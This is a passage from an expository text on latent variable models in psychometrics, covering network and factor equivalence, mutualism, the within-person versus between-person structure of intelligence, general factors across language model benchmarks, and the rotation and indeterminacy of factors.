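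Suppose that every pair of symptoms has a link and that each link is a product of two numbers, $\omega_{ij} = a_i a_j$, one for each symptom. The matrix of links then has rank one. Write $s = \sum_i a_i x_i$ for the weighted sum of the symptoms. Squaring $s$ gives every product $a_i a_j x_i x_j$ twice, plus the terms $a_i^2x_i^2$, which are constants because $x_i^2$ is always 1. The Ising model therefore becomes

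$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \tau_i x_i\Big)\, e^{s^2/2}.$$

The squared sum ties the symptoms together. A standard integral of the normal curve replaces it with something simpler:

$$e^{s^2/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s\theta - \theta^2/2}\, d\theta .$$

To check it, write the exponent on the right as $s^2/2 - (\theta - s)^2/2$. The second part is a normal curve centred on $s$, which integrates to $\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since $s$ now appears only as a multiple of $\theta$, the expression splits into one factor per symptom:

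$$P(x) \propto \int e^{-\theta^2/2} \prod_i e^{x_i(\tau_i + a_i\theta)}\, d\theta .$$

Dividing each factor by the sum of its values for $x_i = 1$ and $x_i = -1$ turns it into a probability. Multiplying the rest of the integrand by the same sums leaves the total unchanged. The result is

$$P(x) = \int f(\theta)\prod_i P(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta, \qquad P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\tau_i + a_i\theta)}} .$$

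This is an item response model, from the same family as the Rasch model. It has one latent variable $\theta$ with distribution $f(\theta)$, and local independence holds, even though the original model contained only links between symptoms.

For example, suppose three symptoms have thresholds of zero and links of 0.25 between every pair, so that each $a_i$ is 0.5. Each pair of symptoms then correlates at 0.30. The formula for $P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta)$ becomes $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, which is the Rasch model with every difficulty set to zero. One psychologist might fit the Rasch model and infer a latent disorder, and another might fit the Ising model and infer that symptoms trigger each other, but both models give the same probabilities for all eight symptom patterns.

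The equivalence has limits. The distribution $f(\theta)$ isn't the normal distribution that psychometricians usually assume, and with strong links it has two peaks. Networks with missing links also need more than one latent variable. The chain of three symptoms needs two, one for how far all three symptoms agree and one for the contrast between the two ends. Data can therefore count against a sparse network or against a single factor. Epskamp and colleagues simulated 500 people's responses to ten items, using either two factors or a sparse network. A method that shrinks all links a little predicted best for the two-factor data, and one that sets many links to zero did best for the network data. But every Ising network has some equivalent latent variable model, so a defender of latent variables can always match the network's fit by adding more of them.

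Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, point out that mathematical equivalence doesn't make the mechanisms equally plausible. They are right, but judging plausibility requires evidence other than the correlations. People notice that they are tired after sleeping badly, so a link between insomnia and fatigue is easy to believe. It is harder to say how solving a matrix puzzle would help someone define a word.

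### Two factors that come to look like one

Influence between variables can also mislead researchers who accept latent variables and want to know how many there are. Suppose that anxiety and depression are separate factors, each with its own questionnaire items, but that anxiety affects depression over time. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, write the factors at time $t$ as

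$$\eta^t = B\eta^{t-1} + W^t ,$$

where the matrix $B$ contains the effects of each factor on itself and on the other, and $W^t$ stands for new shocks, such as losing a job.

If the shocks die out, the factors after many steps depend on high powers of $B$. The process converges only if no eigenvalue of $B$ exceeds one in absolute value. Any component with an eigenvalue below one in absolute value fades, so two separate factors can survive only if both eigenvalues equal one. VanderWeele and Batty show that $B$ must then be the identity matrix, which means that neither factor affects the other. If either does affect the other, at most one dimension remains.

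For example, suppose anxiety stays constant, and depression at each step is 0.8 times its previous level plus 0.2 times anxiety. If the two start out uncorrelated with equal variances, they correlate at 0.24 after one step, 0.90 after five and 0.99 after ten. Eventually, a person's anxiety determines their depression, and a factor analysis of all the items at that point would find one factor.

VanderWeele and Batty apply this to a dispute over what anxiety and depression scales measure. Feldman concluded in 1993 that self-report scales of the two conditions really measure general negative mood. Norton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2013 from 28 samples of a widely used hospital questionnaire. Both relied on answers from a single point in time. A 2017 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies found that anxiety makes later depression more likely, and that depression does the same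 for later anxiety. The single factor may therefore result from two conditions that reinforce each other.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that shocks die out. Suppose instead that both factors fade by a fifth at each step, that anxiety still adds 0.2 times its level to depression, and that independent shocks of equal size keep arriving. The correlation then settles at about 0.36, and the two factors remain easy to tell apart. VanderWeele and Batty acknowledge that decaying shocks aren't always realistic, but suggest they might be for education and wealth, since large changes in either become rare by middle age. Their more general point doesn't need the assumption. Items can correlate because they share a factor or because their factors affect one another, and data from one occasion can't distinguish these two sources.

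### Intervening and waiting

The obvious way to tell the two explanations apart is to change one variable and see whether the others change. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. If insomnia contributes to feelings of worthlessness, treating it should also reduce those feelings. If the two are connected only through a latent depression, a treatment that affects only insomnia should leave feelings of worthlessness unchanged. Such a treatment is hard to find, because a drug that helps people sleep may also lift their mood directly.

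The separate consequences of symptoms are less useful for this purpose. Insomnia can cause bags under the eyes whether or not depression causes the insomnia. (Such an effect would violate the structural factor model that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt test, but that model makes a stronger claim than that depression causes its symptoms.)

Nobody can raise a teenager's vocabulary overnight while keeping everything else the same, so researchers on intelligence mostly follow people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix reasoning, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They modelled the change in each ability as

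$$\Delta \text{reasoning} = \beta \times \text{earlier reasoning} + \gamma \times \text{earlier vocabulary},$$

plus a constant and a residual, with a matching equation for vocabulary. The coefficient $\gamma$ (gamma) is the coupling. Mutualism predicts positive couplings in both directions. Investment theory, on which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, predicts a coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary. In the version of g theory they tested, a single factor accounts for both scores on each occasion and there are no couplings.

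Both couplings were positive. The standardised effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.203, and that of reasoning on gains in vocabulary was 0.144, so they explained about 4% and 2% of the differences in gains. The mutualism model also fitted far better than the others:

| Model | Chi-square (lower is better) | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 30.08 | 3 |
| Investment | 26.28 | 3 |
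| Mutualism | 0.13 | 2 |

These results favour mutualism over the two specific rivals, but positive couplings are weaker evidence than they look, because measurement error can produce them. Suppose that nobody's ability changes, that the reasoning test correlates at 0.8 with itself on a retest, and that vocabulary correlates with reasoning at 0.5 on both occasions. Someone with a large vocabulary and a poor first reasoning score probably had some bad luck on the reasoning test, and will tend to do better next time. Vocabulary would then have a standardised effect of 0.21 on the "gain" in reasoning, even though neither ability influences the other. Kievit and colleagues also acknowledge that their g model was simple, because it rested on only two subtests.

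Sorjonen and colleagues argued in 2023 that the couplings in this study may be spurious. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) re-examined a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, who had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin couldn't get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough for models of this kind, and fitted five models.

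The original type of model again gave a positive effect of learning on later intelligence (0.293), but the effect in the other direction (0.131) was no longer statistically significant. Two models that ran time backwards implied that each ability *reduced* gains in the other. A model of change scores showed no effect in either direction (−0.011 and −0.052). A fifth model included no direct effects, only stable differences between children and temporary states that affect both tests. All five models fitted well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. This undermines Ren and colleagues' conclusion but isn't evidence against mutualism, since 160 children could easily be too few to detect couplings as small as those Kievit and colleagues reported.

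Other studies have had mixed results. Savi and colleagues list several that support mutualism over g. Kievit and colleagues mention work by Gignac that offers some evidence against mutualism. The strongest form of mutualism implies that the general factor should grow stronger as children develop, and Gignac didn't clearly find this.

### Bifactor models and network models

Models of intelligence tests that include a general factor, g, come in two main versions. In a higher-order model, g affects the subtests only through the group factors. In a bifactor model, every subtest depends directly on a general factor and also on a group factor that is uncorrelated with it. The bifactor model is more flexible and fits better in more than 90% of direct comparisons, although it makes less theoretical sense as an account of g. Some network researchers see this mismatch as support for their view.

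Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, asked whether a network could explain the bifactor model's advantage. They estimated a higher-order model, a bifactor model and a network model for the 15 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They then generated 1,000 datasets of 1,425 simulated people from each model and fitted all three models to every dataset.

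When the higher-order model was true, the usual statistical test wrongly preferred the bifactor model in only 5.9% of cases, close to the test's intended 5% error rate. Bias in the test therefore can't explain the bifactor model's record against the higher-order model. When the network model was true, the bifactor model beat the higher-order model every time. It also did so when the bifactor model itself was true, but then it fitted almost perfectly, which it doesn't do in real data. Kan and colleagues conclude that a network is the more plausible explanation.

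The simulations cast doubt on the higher-order model tested, but they are much weaker evidence for networks, because many other departures from that model would also favour the more flexible bifactor model. A few subtests that depend on two group factors could be enough to produce this result, as an earlier simulation study had found. Kan and colleagues accept that statistical analysis alone can never reveal the true mechanism, and they call for research on how easily network models fit data not generated by a network.

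### Are the estimated links stable?

A network of 15 symptoms has 105 possible links, and a modest sample can't estimate all of them precisely. In 2017 Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms from two large national surveys and concluded that such networks have limited replicability. Borsboom, Fried and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys and reported that the networks replicated very well. They objected that Forbes and colleagues had implemented some of the models incorrectly and used questionable measures of replicability. They also noted that the interviewers had skipped many questions when people lacked the core symptoms, which distorts the correlations. Forbes and colleagues answered that two networks can be similar overall but differ in the particular links, which researchers tend to interpret.

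A 2025 reanalysis by Huth and colleagues suggests that this worry was justified for much of the literature. They calculated how strongly the data supported the presence or absence of each link in 293 networks from 126 published papers. The evidence was inconclusive for about a third of the links, weak for about half, and compelling for fewer than a fifth. Larger samples gave firmer results, so the problem seems to lie mainly in how researchers have used network models rather than in the models themselves.

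A link between two variables can replicate perfectly even if neither influences the other. For continuous scores, researchers usually estimate a link as a partial correlation, the correlation between two variables when all the others in the network are held fixed. In the earlier four-test example, a single factor causes all the scores and no test affects another, but the six partial correlations are all positive, from 0.10 to 0.40. With enough data, a researcher would find the same six links every time and could draw them as a network of mutual influences that doesn't exist.

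Psychometricians now often treat the two kinds of model as complementary. In 2017, Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom proposed fitting a factor model and describing the correlations left between its residuals as a network. Later versions of mutualism, as Savi and colleagues describe them, include central factors such as working memory capacity alongside the couplings, and Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that general factors and mutual influences operate together. A combined model is more believable than either pure account but harder to test, because researchers must estimate how much of each correlation comes from the factor and how much from the couplings. With scores from a single occasion, they can do so only by assuming part of the answer, for example that most of the couplings are zero.

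## Does a factor found across individuals exist inside each one?

Most of what psychologists know about g comes from comparing people with one another. Even if g is a good explanation of why some people score higher than others, it takes a separate argument to show that each person has some amount of general intelligence in their head that produces their answers. The same problem arises when researchers find a general factor across language models.

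### A variable that never varies

In the one-factor model, each person has one value of $\eta$. Within a single person, the factor is therefore constant and can't covary with anything. If Einstein had taken an IQ test every week for a year, his scores would have gone up and down, but his $\eta$ would have stayed the same under the model, so the model couldn't explain any of the changes.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden concluded in 2003 that latent variable models support causal claims only about differences between people. A model can support the claim that Einstein scored higher than John because Einstein was more intelligent, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answer to a particular question. For example, if asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, Einstein might try out some rules, notice that each number is the sum of the previous two, and write 13.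 A description of these steps would include perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

This argument doesn't rule out that a factor can affect an individual even if it stays constant within them. A car's engine is constant, yet it affects how fast the car can go, and a mechanic can show this by fitting a different engine. But we can't detect such an effect from data in which the factor never changes. Someone who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person, which shows that a change in height within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people, but nobody has shown this for intelligence.

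In 1993, Ellis and van den Wollenberg examined local homogeneity, the assumption that a model that holds across people also holds for each person. They showed that this doesn't follow from the model, so researchers have to add it as a further assumption. A small example shows how badly it can fail. Suppose that a score on either of two tests is the sum of a person's stable level and a fluctuation on the day. The stable levels account for 80% of the variance and correlate at 0.7 across people. The fluctuations account for the other 20% and correlate at −0.5, because effort spent on one test is no longer available for the other. On any single day, the correlation across people is

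$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.46 .$$

A psychologist with one day's data would conclude that scores on the two tests are positively correlated, although each person tends to do worse on one test on days when they do better on the other. In simulations where people had different numbers of factors, Molenaar and colleagues similarly found that a model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well, even when most of the people had some other structure.

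### Weinberger's objection

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a cause can't operate only between people. Weinberger relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. If an intervention on g would change test scores in a population, it must change the scores of at least one person. So anyone who says that differences in g cause differences in IQ scores must accept that changing some person's g would change that person's scores.

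Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a latent variable is always relative to other people. If g is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, "John's g is 1" means only that 84% of people are below John. We could lower John's g to zero by changing John, or by leaving him alone and raising the population's average by one standard deviation. As long as test scores are relative too, John's score falls in both cases, as the model predicts. Borsboom compares this to the cyclist Vincenzo Nibali, who wore the yellow jersey in 2014 because he finished first. He would have lost it if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster.

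The reply shows that a purely between-person reading is consistent, but only barely. If we raise the average by making other people more intelligent, we change something within them, which is the kind of change Weinberger said a cause requires. Only replacing them with different people avoids this. The reading also explains little. If John answers 40 questions correctly, he will still answer 40 after more intelligent people move to town, so g in this sense can't explain why he got any of them right. Borsboom admits that the reading is unsatisfying and makes little sense of research such as the search for "genes for intelligence". Weinberger therefore seems right that psychologists usually want to make claims about causes within individuals, but Borsboom also seems right that their models give little support for such claims.

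### A hundred days of testing

To find out whether g describes changes within a person, psychologists have to test the same person many times. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) did this in the COGITO study, reported in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to work on nine tasks in about 100 sessions each over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, such as deciding whether two strings of digits were identical. Three measured episodic memory, such as recalling a list of 36 nouns in order. The other three measured working memory, such as keeping four digits in mind while adding to and subtracting from them.

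For each participant, the researchers calculated how the nine tasks correlated across days. They compared this with how the tasks correlated across participants in a test before the daily sessions began. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the information lost when one probability distribution stands in for another, added up in both directions. For normally distributed scores on $K$ tasks with correlation matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, it is, up to a constant factor,

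$$D = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{-1}) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}) - 2K ,$$

where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices are identical, $D$ is zero. With just two tasks, correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 give a divergence of 0.28, and correlations of 0.7 and zero give 1.92.

If local homogeneity held, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.85. The actual average was 5.90, and no participant's confidence interval included 0.85. For comparison, Schmiedek and colleagues removed g from the between-person correlations by setting those between different abilities to zero, which produced a divergence of only 0.80. The typical participant's pattern of daily fluctuations was therefore much further from the between-person pattern than a pattern with no g was. Participants also diverged from one another, by 6.84 on average.

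People got better at the tasks with practice, and such a trend can make all the scores rise together. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after subtracting each person's slow trends. The divergence hardly changed (5.67), but the evidence for g did:

| | Between people | Within people | Within people, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the nine tasks' weights on the first component (3 if all are equal) | 2.93 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
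| Loading of working memory on g | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loading of episodic memory on g | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Loading of perceptual speed on g | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The first row is the main evidence that g is weaker within people. All nine tasks contribute almost equally to the largest component between people, but very unequally within a typical person, where some may have negative weights. The other rows, which come from factor models of the average correlations, are less clear. Episodic memory is more closely tied to g within people than between them, while perceptual speed is unrelated to g once the trends are removed. So on average the memory tasks share some daily ups and downs, but not all the other tasks share them, as they would if a general factor were responsible.

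Noise is an alternative explanation. If only 40% of the daily variation on each of two tasks were real, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. But Schmiedek and colleagues found reliable differences between days on all nine tasks. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) also cites research on tasks such as vocabulary and inductive reasoning in which variation within people was typically about half as large as variation between them. Noise probably weakened the correlations in COGITO, but it doesn't easily explain why the participants had such different patterns.

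Practice is a more serious problem because it seems to have changed what the tasks measured. The speed tasks correlated at 0.58 with a paper-and-pencil measure of speed before the daily sessions, but at only 0.28 afterwards. The between-person correlations shifted by 4.15 over the study, which isn't far below the 5.90 that separated them from the daily fluctuations. But the later between-person correlations were even further from the daily fluctuations (9.77), so this shift can't be the whole explanation.

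The difference also matters for prediction. The researchers tried to predict how well a person would do on one task from the other eight tasks on the same day. When they used weights estimated from differences between people and removed the trends, their predictions for almost all the tasks were no better than predicting the person's own average.

This is strong evidence against local homogeneity for cognitive abilities, at least in young adults over a few months. It doesn't count against g as a cause of differences between people, because a property of the brain that stays the same for six months would not show up in daily fluctuations. Mutualism, which attributes the positive manifold to influences that build up over years, is also compatible with the result.

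### Do language models have a general factor?

Researchers can do the same kind of analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), an early and large example, analysed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

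Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four separate abilities under a general one, but it failed because it implied negative variances. They settled on a different model after exploring the data. The tests were also not very diverse. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more.

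Later analyses found the same pattern with newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (its description gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17). Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

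Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on this second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

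The highest figure comes from Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models on five benchmarks. Principal components tend to give higher figures than factors. The paper's counts of correlations are inconsistent. It reports that all 28 correlations are positive, which is the right number for eight benchmarks, but elsewhere it attributes the 28 to a set of six, which has only 15 pairs, and it gives 15 for a set of five, which has ten. The correlations are positive in all three sets, but in the set of six, the correlation between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge is only 0.04.

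The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker than the evidence for the rise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would on average give a first component with more than half the variance, so we can conclude very little from the 64%. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, showed a drop from 92% to 77%. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, and models near the top of a test have less room to differ. No second component passed Krakauer's permutation test, which compares the real data with randomly shuffled data.

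Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. When the first component is removed from the five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven are negative. This pattern is mostly an arithmetic result of removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on it, so each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero across benchmarks. Five such sets of scores with equal variances correlate at −0.25 on average, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

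### Why would benchmark scores correlate?

The simplest explanation for these correlations, that newer models are better at everything, accounts for only part of them. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If release date were all the two had in common, they would correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} = 0.58$. They still correlated at 0.47 after Krakauer removed the trend over time, so they have more in common than release date. Across all ten pairs of benchmarks, removing the trend lowered the average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

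Removing the trend leaves differences between models released at about the same time, and some of these models are much larger than others. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score. A straight-line fit on parameter count explains about 29% of the variance in scores, and a curved fit explains somewhat more. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, depends on both parameter count and how much text the model processes. None of the analyses described so far removes the effect of compute, although Epoch AI names compute and release date as reasons to treat the correlations with caution.

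Language model researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's size and measure the effect on its scores. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Anil and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on 27 benchmarks at four sizes, from about 4 to 16 billion parameters. Larger versions did better, though the improvement varied by benchmark. Size is therefore a known common cause of benchmark scores, whereas the cause of human g is still disputed.

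However, a common cause of this kind need not be an ability. It is part of how the model was made and, like years of schooling, could improve many separate abilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this possibility. Across hundreds of models and twelve benchmarks, it finds that different skills benefit from different ways of allocating compute. If compute improved skills only through one general ability, every way of allocating it should improve them in the same proportions.

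Training data that all models share can't explain why some do better than others, although it is another common suggestion because most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. Differences in the amount or quality of data could explain the gaps in performance, and so could shared ancestry. Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals, and Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names. In their data, scores on history and general knowledge lie further towards the two ends than they would in a flat distribution, which suggests a weak group and a strong group. Any two tests that separate these groups will correlate highly, even if their scores are unrelated within each group.

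The choice of benchmarks also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, which load heavily on g in people. The models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a more varied set of tests would produce a weaker general factor.

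*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes to address some of these problems by building scale into the measurement model. Existing scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size and training, often measure capability with principal components, which include the noise in each benchmark. Factor models separate out this noise but omit what researchers know about scale. Combining the two approaches may well give better predictions for new benchmarks, but it can't show what goes on in a particular model, because the data still consist of differences between models.

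### From many models to one

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on many tasks, from a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately but choose to work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally good at mathematics. Spearman and Thomson had the same dispute, and correlations can't settle it in either case.

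Even in the deep world, the general factor would not describe variation within a model. A model's weights are fixed once training is over, so it has one position on the factor, as Einstein has one value of $\eta$. Its performance can still vary from run to run. On one spatial memory test with images, Haznitrama and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.41 on average over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. But separate runs start from the same weights and share no memory, so no temporary state can raise a model's scores on every test at once, and a lucky score on one test doesn't predict a lucky score on another. The between-model factor may be very useful for ranking models. To show that one general ability operates inside a model, researchers would have to alter the network and see whether performance on all kinds of tasks changes together.

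### Human questionnaires and language models

Some researchers give language models personality questionnaires designed for people and compare the scores. This requires measurement invariance, the assumption that an item relates to the latent variable in the same way in both populations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a definition from 1993 that we can write as

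$$P(x \mid \eta, s) = P(x \mid \eta),$$

where $x$ is the answer and $s$ is the population. Among individuals with the same value of $\eta$, the answers must have the same distribution whether the individuals are people or language models. A weaker version requires only equal loadings.

Questionnaires often include reversed items to check for careless answers. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I tend to be quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that scores on ordinary and reversed items correlate between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in language models. Models that agree with an item tend to agree with its opposite too. General response habits of this sort account for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's. If the loadings don't have the same sign in models and people, a model's extraversion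 score isn't comparable with a person's.

Invariance can fail between groups of people too. GYROval points out that a well-known index of social values doesn't measure the same thing in every country, and that researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the invariance requirement. But a reversed sign is a far more drastic failure than most of those they argue about.

A questionnaire written specifically for language models might avoid the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started with 240 items and found five factors, none clearly related to the Big Five. The factors were almost identical in two halves of the data, but a standard factor model fitted badly. When the researchers measured the same qualities with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average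 correlation of −0.07. The factors are reproducible, but at least some may describe how models respond to a question format rather than any wider disposition.

You can also create a population inside a single model by asking it to play many different people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) did this, giving the simulated people personality traits that correlate as they do in humans. The correlations between their scale scores closely matched the human ones ($r = 0.95$), which the method partly guarantees. On new items, the similarity between simulated and human loadings was 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.99 between two halves of a human sample. A model can therefore approximate how people differ from each other without having a personality organised in the same way.

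### Sparse autoencoders as the study of one individual

An SAE analyses a single network over many inputs, so its closest psychometric relative is the P-technique, a factor analysis of one person measured on many occasions. The psychologist Raymond Cattell pioneered this technique, and the analysis of each COGITO participant followed the same principle.

This makes a dictionary feature a better candidate than g for something that operates within an individual. Its activation changes from one input to the next, so researchers can ask whether the network's output changes with it. They also avoid COGITO's main practical problem, because a network with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice.

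Two limits of the P-technique still apply to SAEs. First, factors can differ from person to person, as they do among COGITO participants, so a dictionary learned from one network may not describe others. Second, the method can detect only what varies in the data. An SAE trained entirely on English text doesn't need a feature for English, because the decoder's constant vector $b_{dec}$ can represent anything that is the same on every input. For the same reason, an SAE can't reveal what makes one language model more capable than another if that property is equally present on every input.

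## Can the data single out one set of factors?

Even if a latent variable model is true, whether of many people or of one network, researchers still have to find out from the data which latent variables it contains. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, given the model's assumptions, allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as swapping the names of two factors. The ordinary factor model isn't identifiable, because even with unlimited data, many different sets of factors imply the same correlations. Knowing all the loadings also doesn't determine how much of a factor each person has.

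### Rotating the factors

In matrix form, the model with several factors is

$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\Lambda$ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with one row for each test and one column for each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, the correlation between two tests comes from multiplying their rows entry by entry and adding up the products. The matrix $\Lambda\Lambda^T$ contains all of these correlations. ($T$ as a superscript means that rows and columns swap places.)

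Now multiply $\Lambda$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns the axes without stretching them, so that $QQ^T$ is the identity matrix. Then

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^T = \Lambda QQ^T\Lambda^T = \Lambda\Lambda^T .$$

The new loadings $\Lambda Q$, with the new factors $Q^T\eta$, imply the same correlations as the old ones. If the factors and error terms are normally distributed, the two solutions also make the data equally likely, as Moran and Aragam point out, so nothing computed from the scores can tell them apart.

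For example, suppose that three verbal tests have loadings of 0.8 on a verbal factor and zero on a spatial factor, and that three spatial tests have the reverse pattern. Turn the axes by 45 degrees. One new factor is the sum of the two old ones divided by $\sqrt 2$, and the other is spatial minus verbal divided by $\sqrt 2$:

| | Verbal factor | Spatial factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
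|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Each spatial test | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Two verbal tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the original solution and at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 in the new one. A verbal and a spatial test correlate at zero in both. The new solution has a general factor on which all six tests load positively, even though no verbal test correlates with any spatial test. (With only two tests per factor, the correlations wouldn't even fix how much of each test's variance the factors explain. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, treats this as a separate problem.)

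The ambiguity remains when verbal and spatial tests correlate, as real ones do. Suppose that tests correlate at 0.64 within each group and at 0.32 between groups. A follower of Thurstone can explain this with two abilities that correlate at 0.5, each with loadings of 0.8 on its own tests. A follower of Spearman can explain it with a general factor that has a loading of 0.69 on every test, plus an uncorrelated contrast factor with loadings of 0.4 on the verbal tests and -0.4 on the spatial tests. Both accounts fit the correlations perfectly, but they imply different effects of an intervention. Raising verbal ability alone would improve scores on the three verbal tests, while raising the general factor would improve scores on all six. Gould used rotation to argue against g, but it is just as good an argument against inferring Thurstone's separate abilities from a factor analysis.

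Spearman's original model avoids the rotation problem because it has only one factor. There is no second axis to rotate towards, so only the factor's sign is arbitrary. But the model has another problem, which the mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed in 1928.

### Two sets of scores for the same factor

Let $\hat\eta$ be the factor score, the best prediction of the factor from a weighted sum of the tests, and let $R^2$ be the share of the factor's variance that it accounts for. The factor is then

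$$\eta = \hat\eta + u ,$$

where $u$ is uncorrelated with every test and has variance $1 - R^2$. Now flip the sign of $u$ to get a different variable, $\eta^* = \hat\eta - u$. It also has variance one, and its correlation with each test is still $\lambda_i$, because $u$ contributes nothing to that correlation. Define new error terms as $\varepsilon_i^* = x_i - \lambda_i\eta^*$. They are uncorrelated with $\eta^*$, and the covariance between any two of them is $\lambda_i\lambda_j - \lambda_i\lambda_j = 0$. So $\eta^*$ satisfies every requirement of the model, with the same loadings as $\eta$. The correlation between the two is

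$$R^2 - (1-R^2) = 2R^2 - 1 .$$

Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that no two valid versions of a factor can correlate less than this. For a single factor, $R^2 = S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of $\lambda_i^2/(1-\lambda_i^2)$ over the tests:

| Loadings | $S$ | $R^2$ | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 3.63 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Four of 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Ten of 0.7 | 9.61 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

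With four loadings of 0.5, two versions of the factor can both fit the data perfectly even though a person's position on one predicts almost nothing about their position on the other. Sampling error doesn't cause this, because the calculation assumes the true loadings are known.

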